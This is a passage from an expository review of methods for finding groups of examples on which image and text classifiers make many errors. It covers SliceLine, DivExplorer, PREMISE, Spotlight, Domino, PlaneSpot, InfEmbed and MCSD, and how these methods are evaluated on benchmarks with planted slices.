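For "snow and night", the error rate is 6 times the base rate and the dataset is 20 times as large as the slice, so at α = 0.95 the score is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 19 = 3.80. Adding "blur" to the combination raises the error rate to 80% but makes the slice so small that its score falls.

SliceLine avoids most of the counting by calculating the highest score a slice could have. For example, "snow and blur", which is missing from the table, lies inside "blur", so it has at most 100 images and 12 errors. SliceLine also sets a minimum slice size, by default 32 images or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. At best, then, "snow and blur" has 12 errors in 32 images, which would score 1.10. "Snow" has already scored 1.23, so if the user wants only the single best slice, SliceLine can drop "snow and blur" without looking at any images. The same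 limits on size and errors apply to every narrower slice, such as "snow, night and blur", so SliceLine can drop those too without losing the best slice.

How many conditions a search can combine depends on the data. Sagadeeva and Boehm ran SliceLine on 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo, which gave about 75.6 million single conditions. Only 209 covered enough rows to keep, and a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six conditions in less than 45 minutes. Two much smaller datasets, on the US census and on forest cover, were harder to search. Their columns are strongly correlated, so even long combinations cover many rows, and the researchers stopped at three or four conditions. SliceLine is guaranteed to find the best slices only among combinations up to the length the user allows.

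The method is now available as a built-in function in SystemDS, Apache's open-source machine-learning system, and as a Python library, which de Daran documents in *Sliceline* (2025).

Choosing α is harder. In the table, "snow and night" ranks first when α is 0.95, and "snow" when it is 0.80. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe 0.5 as the balanced setting, but no slice can score above zero there, because it would have to contain more than 100% of the errors. Their experiments mostly use 0.95.

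### The best group at each size

Subgroup discovery is the search for groups in which an outcome, such as classifier error, is distributed differently than in the data as a whole. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, argue against combining a group's size and deviation in a single score, because any weighted score commits the user to one trade-off between them, usually implicitly. They instead look for the group that deviates most at each minimum size.

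They measure deviation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the outcome is an error, the base error rate is *p* and the group's error rate is *r*, this is

KL = *r* log₂(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log₂((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)).

It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. It also grows when a group has unusually few errors, so someone looking for failures has to check which rate is higher.

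The main theorem assumes that the data divides into "atoms", regions in which the outcome has the same distribution throughout. For any minimum size, some best group then consists of whole atoms plus part of at most one other. If a group includes parts of two atoms, swapping members of one for the same number from the other leaves the group's size unchanged. Because KL divergence is a convex function of the error rate, swapping in at least one of the two directions never reduces the deviation, so the swaps can continue until one of the two atoms is entirely inside or entirely outside the group.

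If the atoms in the invented example are the four combinations of snow and night, the best group with a minimum of 50 images is snow at night, with an error rate of 60%. With a minimum of 100, it is those 50 images plus any 50 other snow images, at about 37%. With a minimum of 200, it is all the snow images, at 25%, and with a minimum of 400, it is every image with snow or night, at 16%. The analyst can look at the whole series before deciding what size is useful. Slice Finder and SliceLine cannot return the group of 400, because they join conditions only with "and".

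In practice the atoms are unknown, so Yang and colleagues estimate them with a tree-based model. They then choose among them greedily, because finding the best combination of whole atoms exactly is computationally intractable in the worst case. Their method had the best average rank on 19 datasets across a range of minimum sizes. The outcomes in these tests were continuous quantities, not classifier errors, so the method's performance on error slices is still unknown.

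Yang and colleagues also show that weighting by size doesn't protect against noise. They simulated one group that really deviated from the background and a larger one sampled at random from it. When the first group had 30 examples, a size-weighted score ranked the random group higher more than 20% of the time.

### DivExplorer: sharing out a slice's errors

DivExplorer, which Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis introduced in *Looking for Trouble* (2021), also doesn't use a combined score. The user sets a minimum size, and DivExplorer returns every slice at least that large. It uses frequent-itemset mining, a technique for finding products that shoppers often buy together, but treats images as the shopping baskets and characteristics as the products. A combination can't appear in more images than any of its parts, so the algorithm can drop it as soon as one part is too rare. As it searches, it counts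 the errors in each remaining combination. For error rates, a slice's *divergence* is its error rate minus the base error rate.

In the invented table, the divergence is 15 percentage points for snow, 8 for night and 50 for snow and night together. DivExplorer divides the 50 points between the two characteristics using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of a joint effort. A characteristic's share is the average amount that it adds to the divergence, over all the orders in which the conditions could be added:

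- Snow adds 15 points if it comes first and 50 − 8 = 42 if it comes second, an average of 28.5.
- Night adds 8 points if it comes first and 50 − 15 = 35 if it comes second, an average of 21.5.

The two shares always add up to the slice's divergence. A slice with three conditions has six orders to average over, and the calculation needs the divergence of every smaller combination of those conditions. DivExplorer always has these values, because removing conditions from a large enough slice leaves a slice that is at least as large.

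The shares describe error rates in groups of existing images, not what would happen if someone removed the snow from a picture. If all the snow photographs came from one camera with a foggy lens, and the fog caused the errors, snow would still get 28.5 points, even though removing the snow would not prevent the errors. Shares also depend on which characteristics are in the description. If every snow picture also has the tag "white ground" and no other picture does, the slice "snow and white ground" has a divergence of 15 points, and each characteristic gets 7.5. Snow now appears half as important as it did alone, though neither the images nor the classifier has changed.

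### Long lists, overlap and PREMISE

A complete list of slices contains a lot of repetition. Some of it is easy to spot, as with the married people and the husbands. Other slices have high error rates only because they overlap with a worse one. In the invented table, night photographs have an error rate of 18%, and SliceLine gives them a positive score. But 50 of the 250 night photographs also show snow, and those account for 30 of the 45 errors. The other 200 have an error rate of 7.5%, which is below the base rate. A developer who collected more ordinary night photographs would be adding images of a kind the classifier already handles well. A simple check is to recalculate a slice's error rate without the images that a worse slice covers.

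Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, go further by judging the whole set of patterns together. Their program, PREMISE, works on text. It treats each word as a characteristic that a question or sentence either contains or lacks, so there are thousands of characteristics. Slice Finder did not finish any run on their data within 12 hours.

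PREMISE uses the *minimum description length* principle, which says that the best description of some data is the one that allows the shortest encoding of the description and the data together. Suppose someone knows which 400 of 1,000 questions a classifier got wrong, and we want to tell them which 100 questions contain the word "many". Picking out 100 questions from 1,000 takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose them, or about 464 bits. If 80 of the 100 are among the errors, picking out 80 of the 400 wrong answers and 20 of the 600 right ones separately takes about 407 bits, so the link between "many" and the errors saves 57 bits. If only 40 of the 100 were errors, the same share as in the data overall, the saving would be about 4 bits.

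Each pattern also lengthens the message, because the message has to include the pattern itself. Naming one word out of a vocabulary of 2,429 takes about 11 bits. A pattern that repeats what another pattern has already covered saves fewer bits than it adds, so the set stays short. PREMISE starts with single words and repeatedly adds, extends or merges patterns, each time making the change that saves the most bits, until no change shortens the message. A candidate must also pass a significance test. A pattern can contain alternatives, such as "what" together with one of "color", "colors" or "colour". The search is greedy, so it might miss the best set.

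Hedderich and colleagues first applied PREMISE to two programs that answer questions about pictures. Visual7W, which chooses among four answers, was right 54% of the time, and a newer program, LXMERT, was right about 70% of the time on a different task. PREMISE found 29 patterns associated with errors for Visual7W and 41 for LXMERT, while classification trees produced 4,309 and 3,371. The patterns PREMISE found for Visual7W included "how many", "what color", "left to" and "what does … say", which suggests problems with counting, colors, positions and reading signs. LXMERT also had the counting pattern but none for color or position. Hedderich and colleagues take this as a sign that LXMERT handles color and position better, though the two programs answered different sets of questions.

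Patterns associated with correct answers were also informative. Visual7W did well on questions about who took the photo, because the answer is nearly always "photographer". It also did well on questions about the time on a clock, where the expected answer was usually a placeholder for words outside its vocabulary, so it was marked correct without reading the clock.

The second case was a program that finds names of people, places and organisations in text. Its F1 score, which combines how many names it finds with how many of its finds are right, was 0.93 on the kind of text it was trained on and 0.61 on OntoNotes, a broader collection. PREMISE returned 190 patterns in a few hours. Anchors, which explains predictions one at a time, took several days and produced about 4,100. Some of the 190 pointed to differences in the data, such as how the text encodes brackets and how the labels treat "Wall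 Street". Others, with words like "God" and "Jesus", led to Bible passages in which nobody had labelled any names.

To test whether the patterns were useful, the researchers picked five training sentences containing each of the top 50 and trained the program further on them. Its F1 score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 when they picked sentences at random. The advantage was real across 20 repetitions, but part of it may come from learning how OntoNotes is labelled. For example, a program that learned to ignore names in Bible passages would score higher without being any better at finding names.

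A short list also leaves out some patterns. If a word appeared in just five of the 1,000 questions and the classifier got all five wrong, including the word would save under 7 bits, fewer than it takes to name it. PREMISE would drop the word, which is usually sensible with so few cases but unfortunate if those five questions matter a great deal. An exhaustive list is more useful to someone who already has a particular group in mind, because they can look it up.

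### Where the characteristics come from

All these methods need someone or something to supply the characteristics first. With tables, this is often trivial. Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov (2024), in *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data*, describe finding error slices in a bank's records by comparing the error rate for each job category with the average for the same class. They note that this assumes the relevant characteristic is already a column in the table.

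Photographs rarely come with such columns. People can add them, as the ImageNet-X annotators did, but many combinations will appear in very few images. In a class with 50 validation images, two unrelated factors that are each present in a fifth of the images will occur together in only about two. The ImageNet-X error ratios don't cover combinations, because they count only the main factor of each image.

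Models that take both images and text can now do the labelling. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4V to propose characteristics and then tag every image. The prompts cover the main object, the background, the image as a whole, how pairs of images differ, and which features could make two classes hard to tell apart. Tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 requests running at once. HiBug2 then builds combinations level by level, dropping any with fewer than 10 images, and removes slices on which the classifier does better than on a broader slice containing them.

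The broad range of characteristics helped reveal that BLIP, one of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tested, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when a man-made object, such as a zoo fence, was in the picture. A list restricted to features of the bear would have missed this. Chen and colleagues accept that GPT-4V makes some tagging mistakes but argue that a few won't change a slice's average. That is reasonable if the mistakes are random, but less so if GPT-4V also tends to mistag the images that the classifier gets wrong, such as blurred ones.

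They tested HiBug2 on five ImageNet classes of bear, including teddy bears. A combination of three characteristics counted as an error slice if the classifier's accuracy on it was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. This gave 1,086 error slices for a small image classifier they trained themselves (ResNet18), 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP.

ResNet18's 1,086 error slices overlap, so they do not represent 1,086 separate problems. The test used at most 850 images per class, or 4,250 in total. If ResNet18 classified 78% of them correctly, as it did on a separate test set, it made at most about 935 errors, fewer than the number of error slices. An image with 20 characteristics, for example, belongs to 1,140 combinations of three, and one error counts against all of them. The number of slices therefore depends heavily on how many characteristics there are and how they overlap,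 and the totals do not show that ResNet18 has nearly three times as many weaknesses as BLIP. Some slices may also be due to chance, since a slice can contain as few as 10 images.

Chen and colleagues tried fixing one slice by training ResNet18 further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on images from overlapping slices, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the remaining images. They concluded that error slices are not distinct bugs. One experiment on one slice is weak evidence for that, but the overlap in the tags also supports it. The fall on the remaining images suggests that fixing slices one at a time could make the classifier worse overall.

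An engineer can still use the list to choose new training images without reading all of it. Chen and colleagues added about 500 images, prioritizing those that matched the worst slices, and ResNet18's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding the same number of random images raised it to 81.7%, almost two thirds of that gain.

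## Finding groups of errors when no characteristics are recorded

Slice Finder, SliceLine and DivExplorer need named characteristics, but slice discovery methods don't. They look for groups of examples that lie close together in an embedding and that the classifier often gets wrong. Somebody then has to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues stated the task formally when they introduced Domino. They assume that the data contains *k* hidden slices, each corresponding to a concept that an expert would recognise, and that the classifier does clearly worse on each of them. For every example, the variable *S*⁽ʲ⁾ is 1 if the example belongs to slice *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A slice discovery method receives the trained classifier and a set of labelled examples, but not the values of *S*. It returns several slicing functions,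 written ψ, each of which takes an input *X* with its true label *Y* and answers 1 for "in the slice" or 0 for "not in the slice". The method succeeds if, for every hidden slice *u*, at least one of its functions *v* satisfies

P(*S*⁽ᵘ⁾ = 1 | ψ⁽ᵛ⁾(*X*, *Y*) = 1) > β.

In words, the function's *precision*, the share of the examples it picks that belong to the hidden slice, must be greater than β.

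Precision doesn't measure how much of the slice the function finds. In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, a function that picked only the misclassified zebras with people would have a precision of 1.

### Three design choices

Plumb and colleagues compare slice discovery methods by three design choices. The first is the embedding, which determines which examples count as similar. The second is whether and how to compress each embedding into fewer numbers. Many methods do this because clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions, but compression can discard the difference that matters. The third is the shape of the slices a method can return. Barlow, for example, uses decision trees that split the embedding by thresholds on single features, so its slices are boxes.

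| Method | Embedding | Compressed to | Shape of a slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | a separate, adversarially trained network | not compressed | box |
| GEORGE | the classifier's own | at most 2 numbers | bell-shaped cloud |
| Spotlight | the classifier's own | not compressed | ball with a soft edge |
| Domino | CLIP | 128 numbers | bell-shaped cloud |
| PlaneSpot | the classifier's own | 2 numbers | bell-shaped cloud |
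| InfEmbed | estimated effects of training examples | 100 numbers | cluster around a centre |
| MCSD | CLIP, for images | not compressed | any set of linked neighbours |

### Searching for a region of high loss

A simple approach is to cluster the examples and check which clusters have the most errors. GEORGE, a forerunner from 2020, clusters the examples of each class separately. Its main purpose was to train a classifier that does well even on its worst cluster, rather than to show the clusters to people. Clustering can also take errors into account directly if each example's loss is appended to its embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the hundreds of other numbers in the embedding outweigh the loss.

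d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one region of high loss at a time instead of dividing up the whole embedding. Their method, Spotlight, gives example *i* the weight

*kᵢ* = max(1 − τ‖*xᵢ* − μ‖², 0),

where *xᵢ* is the example's embedding, μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ controls how narrow it is. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. With τ = 0.25, for instance, an example at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and examples at distance 2 or more have none. The program moves the centre and changes the width to maximise the weighted average loss,

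Σ *kᵢℓᵢ* / Σ *kᵢ*, subject to Σ *kᵢ* ≥ *S*,

where *ℓᵢ* is the classifier's loss on example *i*.

Without the minimum total weight *S*, the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst example. The minimum also favours dense regions. A small spotlight can reach the required weight in a dense region, but in a sparse one it has to widen until it includes dissimilar examples, which usually lowers the average loss. The search starts with a spotlight that covers all the data and gradually narrows it. To find another region, the program reduces the loss of each example in proportion to its weight in the first spotlight and searches again.

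The size *S* is a matter of judgement. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the data and settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data, because small spotlights contained too few examples to show a pattern and large ones contained too much variety.

Spotlight was tested on a gender classifier for photographs of faces. The first five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Spotlight had no access to the dataset's age and race labels, which confirmed the differences in age and race. The dataset had no labels for some of the other groups, such as profile views.

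In a second test, an English-language classifier sorted 20,000 Amazon reviews into positive and negative. The first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently called negative. By contrast, nearly all the reviews with the highest individual losses were mislabelled, such as a complaint about a CD that came with a four- or five-star rating. A search for regions can miss labelling mistakes that a ranking by loss would catch, because these mistakes have high losses but needn't lie close together.

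This evidence is mostly qualitative, since the researchers judged the patterns by looking at the examples. They also report more ambiguous results on chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset.

### Modelling appearance and errors together

The loss can be equally high for a miss and a false alarm, so one spotlight may contain both. Domino separates them by modelling the true label and the prediction along with the embedding. It assumes that each example comes from one of 25 groups. Within a group, the embedding *z* follows a bell-shaped (normal) distribution around a centre, and the label *y* and the prediction *ŷ* each have their own probabilities. The program then adjusts the groups to maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how well they account for the data:

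log-likelihood = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*Sⱼ*) × P(*zᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) × P(*yᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^γ × P(*ŷᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^γ.

The outer sum runs over the examples and the inner sum over the groups. The exponent γ sets how much weight the label and prediction get relative to the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10 and advise users to lower it if the groups look incoherent and raise it if they contain too few errors.

An invented example shows how strong that setting is. Suppose the classifier has missed a collapsed lung, and the image could belong to either of two equally large groups of collapsed lungs. The classifier misses 20% of the lungs in group A and 80% in group B. With γ = 1, the prediction favours group B by a factor of 4. With γ = 10, it favours B by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The embedding can still outweigh this because it consists of 128 numbers. If each number fits group A 12% better, the combined factor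 in favour of A is 1.12¹²⁸, or about two million.

After fitting the groups, Domino reports those in which the mix of predicted classes differs most from the mix of true classes. If a group contained equal numbers of misses and false alarms, the two mixes would match, and Domino would not report it even if every prediction were wrong. To make such groups less likely, Domino starts each group with examples that share a label and a prediction.

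However, a high γ can separate misclassified images from correctly classified images that look just like them. The resulting slice has a very high error rate, but that rate doesn't show how often the classifier fails on images of that kind.

Plumb and colleagues' method, PlaneSpot, relies less on the classifier's output. It uses scvis, a program that keeps similar items close together, to place the embeddings of all images in one class on a two-dimensional map. PlaneSpot scales each side of the map to length 1 and adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight. It then fits bell-shaped clusters and ranks them by error rate times number of errors, which gives the same order as Barlow's importance value.

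In the main tests the weight was 0.025, so the confidence axis was only a fortieth as long as the sides of the map. But on 20 tuning datasets, including the axis at this weight raised the share of planted error slices that PlaneSpot found from 57% to 95%.

Describing each image with more than two numbers didn't help in these tests. On 50 other synthetic datasets, PlaneSpot found 85% of the planted slices with two dimensions, 86% with four and 53% with sixteen. The images varied in only six to eight ways, which probably made it easier for two dimensions to be enough. The share of slices found fell to 70% with principal component analysis, a compression method that preserves the directions of greatest variation rather than the closest neighbours.

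People can also inspect a flat map by eye. An earlier study had reported that an ImageNet classifier relies on hands to recognise the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, which suggested that the classifier would do worse on tench without people. The map suggested a narrower problem, so Plumb and colleagues collected new photographs from Google Images. The classifier was right on all 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 under water. This fits their view that water is the problem, although the five-image gap between the first and last groups could be chance.

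### Grouping errors by the training examples behind them

Most of these methods group examples that look alike. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) aim for coherent slices, which they define as slices whose errors are "wrong for the same reason". They use their method, InfEmbed, to look for that reason in the training data.

InfEmbed relies on *influence functions*, which estimate how the loss on a test example *z* would change if somebody removed a training example *z′* and trained the classifier again:

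influence(*z′*, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z′*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists how the loss on *z* changes with each network weight. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. The influence is positive if *z′* helped the classifier with *z* and negative if it did harm.

Each test example therefore has a list of influences, one for each training example, and InfEmbed aims to group test examples with similar lists. The lists are as long as the training set, so InfEmbed replaces them with *influence embeddings* of about 100 numbers. It computes the influence of a training example on a test example as the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Wang and colleagues prove that examples with similar embeddings have similar lists of influences. They then cluster the embeddings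 with *k*-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each example to the nearest of *k* centres.

For a classifier with a single layer, the similarity between two examples is easy to write down. Leaving out the Hessian, it is

(*y* − *p*)ᵀ(*y′* − *p′*) × *x*ᵀ*x′*,

where *x* is the embedding, *y* has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and *p* holds the classifier's probabilities. Suppose there are three classes (cat, dog and horse), and the classifier gives a cat the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Then *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.8, −0.1). The first factor is 1.46 for another cat with the same probabilities, 0.07 for a cat that the classifier recognises with a probability of 0.95 (and dog at 0.03), and −1.43 for a dog with the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Errors of the same kind therefore attract each other without a setting like Domino's γ.

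This also means that InfEmbed tends to separate an error from correct predictions on similar images. Wang and colleagues applied it to a news classifier that got 475 of 7,600 articles wrong. They looked for slices with at most 10% accuracy and found nine. Together, these slices held 452 articles, with an accuracy of 3%, and included about 92% of all the errors. One contained 45 business articles that the classifier had labeled "world", and the researchers suggest that country names caused the errors. That is a useful lead, but the slice contains only articles that the classifier got wrong, so it doesn't show how often country names cause errors. In another slice, articles about companies such as Google and Intel had the label "science/technology", and the classifier's label, "business", may have been just as good.

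InfEmbed explains a slice by listing its *slice opponents*, the training examples with the most harmful total influence on the slice. In one ImageNet slice, the classifier mostly mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, and the strongest opponents were pictures of horned vipers. Another slice contained both vine snakes and analog clocks. Its opponents came from various classes but all showed a clock hand, which the researchers think the classifier confuses with a snake.

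Wang and colleagues treat the opponents as the root cause of the errors, but they identify the opponents using several approximations. An influence function estimates the effect of retraining from the slopes and curvature at the final weights. InfEmbed also replaces the inverse of *H* with a much simpler matrix, estimated from part of the training data. For ImageNet, it used the weights in only two parts of the network. The ranking of the opponents could change if any of these approximations were poor for the examples concerned.

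Even exact influences would show only that removing certain horned viper images from the training data helps with sidewinders, not whether the scales, the sand or the labels were responsible. The researchers acknowledge that users have to infer the cause themselves. The program also always returns a list of opponents, even when the problem is that the training data lacks something. The review classifier that failed on Spanish was trained only on English sentences, so its opponents would be English sentences, and removing them wouldn't help it classify Spanish reviews.

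The best evidence for the claim comes from a test with a planted cause. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray of one age group, mid-puberty, in a bone-age dataset and left the test images unchanged. The worst slice consisted of test images from that age group, and around 80% of its opponents were training images with the added signal. Because all the mid-puberty training images had the signal, this figure can't fully separate the effect of the signal from that of the age group. But training images from the same class would normally help, so the harm done by so many of them suggests that the signal played a part. A more direct test would be to remove the opponents, retrain the classifier and see whether performance on the slice improves.

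### Following neighbours instead of drawing a boundary

A group of similar images can form a curved shape in the embedding instead of a ball or an oval cloud. Photographs of a face turning from left to right, for example, might form a curved band in which each image is close to the next but the two ends are far apart. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) designed the method MCSD for such cases in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. They assume that images lie close to a *manifold*, a curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many.

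MCSD approximates this surface with a network of neighbours. It links each example to its ten nearest neighbours, setting *qᵢⱼ* to 1 if *j* is one of *i*'s ten nearest neighbours and 0 if it isn't. The *manifold compactness* of a slice is the number of links inside it divided by the number of examples in it. This is the average number of an example's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice, so the maximum is 10.

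MCSD then gives each example a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ *wᵢℓᵢ* + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*,

while keeping the total weight below a set share of the data, either 1% or 5%. The first part rewards high losses and the second rewards links between members. Spotlight and Domino encourage coherence only through the shape of their slices, whereas MCSD makes it part of the objective. Like Spotlight, it needs only the losses and so also works for tasks such as object detection.

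The setting λ has a large effect on which images end up in the slice. Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on a classifier that recognises blond hair in the celebrity photographs of CelebA, and used λ = 2 for the blond images. With this setting, an image whose ten neighbours are all in the slice adds at least 20 to the total, even if the classifier got it right. The loss on an error adds only 4.6 when the classifier gave the correct answer a probability of 1%. The slice can therefore include correctly classified images that resemble the errors, which makes its error rate more informative.

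To measure that rate, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the slice from embeddings alone and applied it to new images of the same class. The classifier was right on 33.8% of the blond images the network selected, compared with 76.4% of all blond images. The sample they show from the slice contains only men, which suggests that the classifier associates blond hair with women.

The same experiment shows that coherence can help find errors as well as describe them. With λ = 0, MCSD collects the images with the highest losses. The small network trained on those images selected new ones, and the classifier was right on 27.8% of them. With λ = 0.8, accuracy on the selected images fell to 18.1%, probably because some high-loss images are one-off mistakes, from which the network can't learn where to expect more errors. At λ = 3, accuracy rose to 45.1% because the search gave too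 much priority to links.

In driving scenes, MCSD found night-time images on which a detector did badly at finding pedestrians and traffic lights, but for traffic lights, Spotlight found images on which the detector did even worse. On chest X-rays, MCSD's slice for healthy patients consisted of images taken from the left side. The classifier was right on 63.3% of that slice, compared with 91.0% of healthy patients overall. The dataset records the direction of each X-ray, so comparing accuracy across directions could have found this pattern too.

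Yu and colleagues report that MCSD produces the most compact slices in every test. This is expected because MCSD maximises compactness and they chose λ by compactness in these case studies. Tests with known answers provide better evidence.

### Testing the methods on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of the error slices of a real classifier, so researchers plant slices and count how many a method recovers. Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,235 settings, each consisting of a dataset, a trained classifier and one or more planted slices. The data includes photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted slices in three ways:

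- For rare slices, they cut a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class in the training data.
- For correlation slices, they selected the data so that the class went together with another characteristic. If blond hair goes with being a woman, the slice consists of blond men and of women with other hair colours.
- For noisy-label slices, they changed between 1% and 30% of the labels in a subclass.

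Eyuboglu and colleagues scored each method by precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This may understate its success, because a trained classifier can have other real weaknesses, and a method gets no credit for finding them. They therefore also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slices were random, and Domino generally scored higher on these.

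A simple method did surprisingly well on this benchmark. It sorts the examples by true label and prediction, so that all the misses form one group and all the false alarms another. It beat Domino on correlation slices in photographs, because the errors themselves can form the planted slice. For example, a classifier that judged hair colour entirely by sex would misclassify exactly the blond men and the women with other hair colours. Listing these errors scores well but does not show what they have in common. Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings (57%), so overall averages depend heavily on the type of slice that least needs a slice discovery method.

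Domino's clustering was much more useful for rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, where its precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next-best method, when both used the same embeddings. Wang and colleagues later reported that InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type. On rare slices in photographs, for example, InfEmbed scored 0.65 and Domino scored 0.40.

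To measure how often methods report slices that aren't real, Plumb and colleagues needed a complete list of the real ones. They built SpotCheck, a benchmark of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes in which the classifier has to say whether there is a square. They created 100 datasets and trained a separate ResNet-18 classifier on each. The images in a dataset vary in six to eight features, such as colour, texture and position. Each classifier has one to three planted slices, each a combination of five to seven features. To plant a slice, the team gave every training image in it the wrong label. The classifiers were right on 99% of images outside the slices and almost none inside.

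In SpotCheck, a reported group matches a planted slice if at least 80% of the group's images belong to that slice. The *discovery rate* is the share of planted slices for which the matching groups together contain at least 80% of that slice's images. Unlike precision-at-10, this measure requires a method to find most of the slice. The *false discovery rate* is the share of reported groups that match no planted slice. Plumb and colleagues also planted slices in classifiers trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder. They analysed the 65 classifiers that had learned all the intended weaknesses.

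| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even the best method missed about half the planted slices in real photographs. The false discovery rates also make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they exclude every configuration in which a method found no planted slice. COCO has no false discovery rate because its classifiers may have real weaknesses that nobody planted.

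Wang and colleagues reran SpotCheck with a subset of the features and reported a discovery rate of 91% for InfEmbed and 85% for PlaneSpot. InfEmbed's false discovery rate was also higher, at 15% compared with 7%.

As the number of planted slices rose from one to three, the slices became harder to find and false discoveries increased. Slices that combine more features are rarer, and every method except Spotlight had more trouble finding them. All four methods were less likely to find slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. The most common problem was merging two or more planted slices into one group. Plumb and colleagues looked at ten configurations in which PlaneSpot had done this often. In eight of them the slices were clearly separate on its map, so the embedding contained the information needed to separate them and the clustering failed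 to use it.

Spotlight's results also depended on its minimum size setting. On the 20 tuning configurations, it found 88% of the planted slices when the minimum was set to 1% or 2% of the data, but only 49% at 0.5% and 48% at 4%. The 1% and 2% settings also differed in which slices they found, depending on how specific those slices were. Someone with a real classifier has no planted slices to tune on and could easily choose a bad setting without noticing.

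It's also unclear how well planted slices represent natural ones. Plumb and colleagues tried leaving a slice out of the training data, which is closer to the way many real gaps arise, but the classifiers then did about as well on the slice as elsewhere. When they mislabeled 30% of a slice's training images instead of all of them, the intended weaknesses appeared in only 5 of 50 configurations. Yu and colleagues checked the 886 settings in the public release of Domino's benchmark and found that the classifiers did better than average on a number of the planted slices, so they used only the worst-performing slice in each setting.

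In Yu and colleagues' comparison, MCSD had the highest precision-at-10 for all three types of slice, with 47% for correlation slices, 61% for rare slices and 61% for noisy-label slices. Domino scored 36%, 53% and 52% respectively. PlaneSpot came last, with 26%, 18% and 29%, although it had been the best of the four methods in Plumb and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues gave every method CLIP embeddings, whereas Plumb and colleagues used the classifier's own embeddings for PlaneSpot.

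### What the embedding leaves out

No clustering method can separate images that the embedding places together. For example, an embedding might arrange photographs by what they show and hardly reflect blur. Clustering might then produce 20 groups of 50 photographs, such as dogs, beaches and kitchens, with five blurred photographs in each. If the classifier gets 60% of the blurred photographs and 10% of the others wrong, every cluster has an expected error rate of 15%, the same as the base rate, so none stands out even though blur makes an error six times as likely.

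The classifier's own embedding has a different weakness. Because the network is trained to assign labels, its embedding may discard information that doesn't help with that task. If the network never learned to tell a rare subclass from a common one, its embedding may mix the two. This fits the results Eyuboglu and colleagues got when they changed only the embedding and kept Domino's clustering the same. For classifiers trained on photographs, precision-at-10 was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP than with the classifier's own embedding. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A classifier that uses sex to predict hair colour has to represent sex in some form, so its own embedding is likely to separate men from women.

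The classifier's own embedding sometimes works better than CLIP's. On SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues replaced the CLIP embedding in Domino with the classifier's own, and the discovery rate rose from 64% to 80%. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, few of which resemble SpotCheck's, so its embedding may not have captured the small differences in texture and position that defined the slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to do badly on X-rays and brain recordings, so they trained new embedding networks on these inputs paired with doctors' reports.

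An outside embedding such as CLIP can also group images by properties that the classifier doesn't use. Among the CelebA images without blond hair, MCSD found a slice of women in photographs that looked as if they came from the twentieth century. The classifier was right on 75.7% of that slice, compared with 98.2% of all images without blond hair. CLIP evidently places such photographs close together, but the classifier's errors may not depend on their vintage look. The cause may instead be faded colours or bright studio lighting, or the hair may be so light that the labels are doubtful.

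## Putting a group of errors into words

The slice of vintage-looking photographs could be interpreted in several ways, and MCSD leaves the interpretation to whoever looks at it. Somebody has to say what the images have in common before a developer can collect more of them or warn users about them. The result is a *hypothesis*, a statement that names a group on which somebody believes the model underperforms, such as "the detector misses stop signs in snow".

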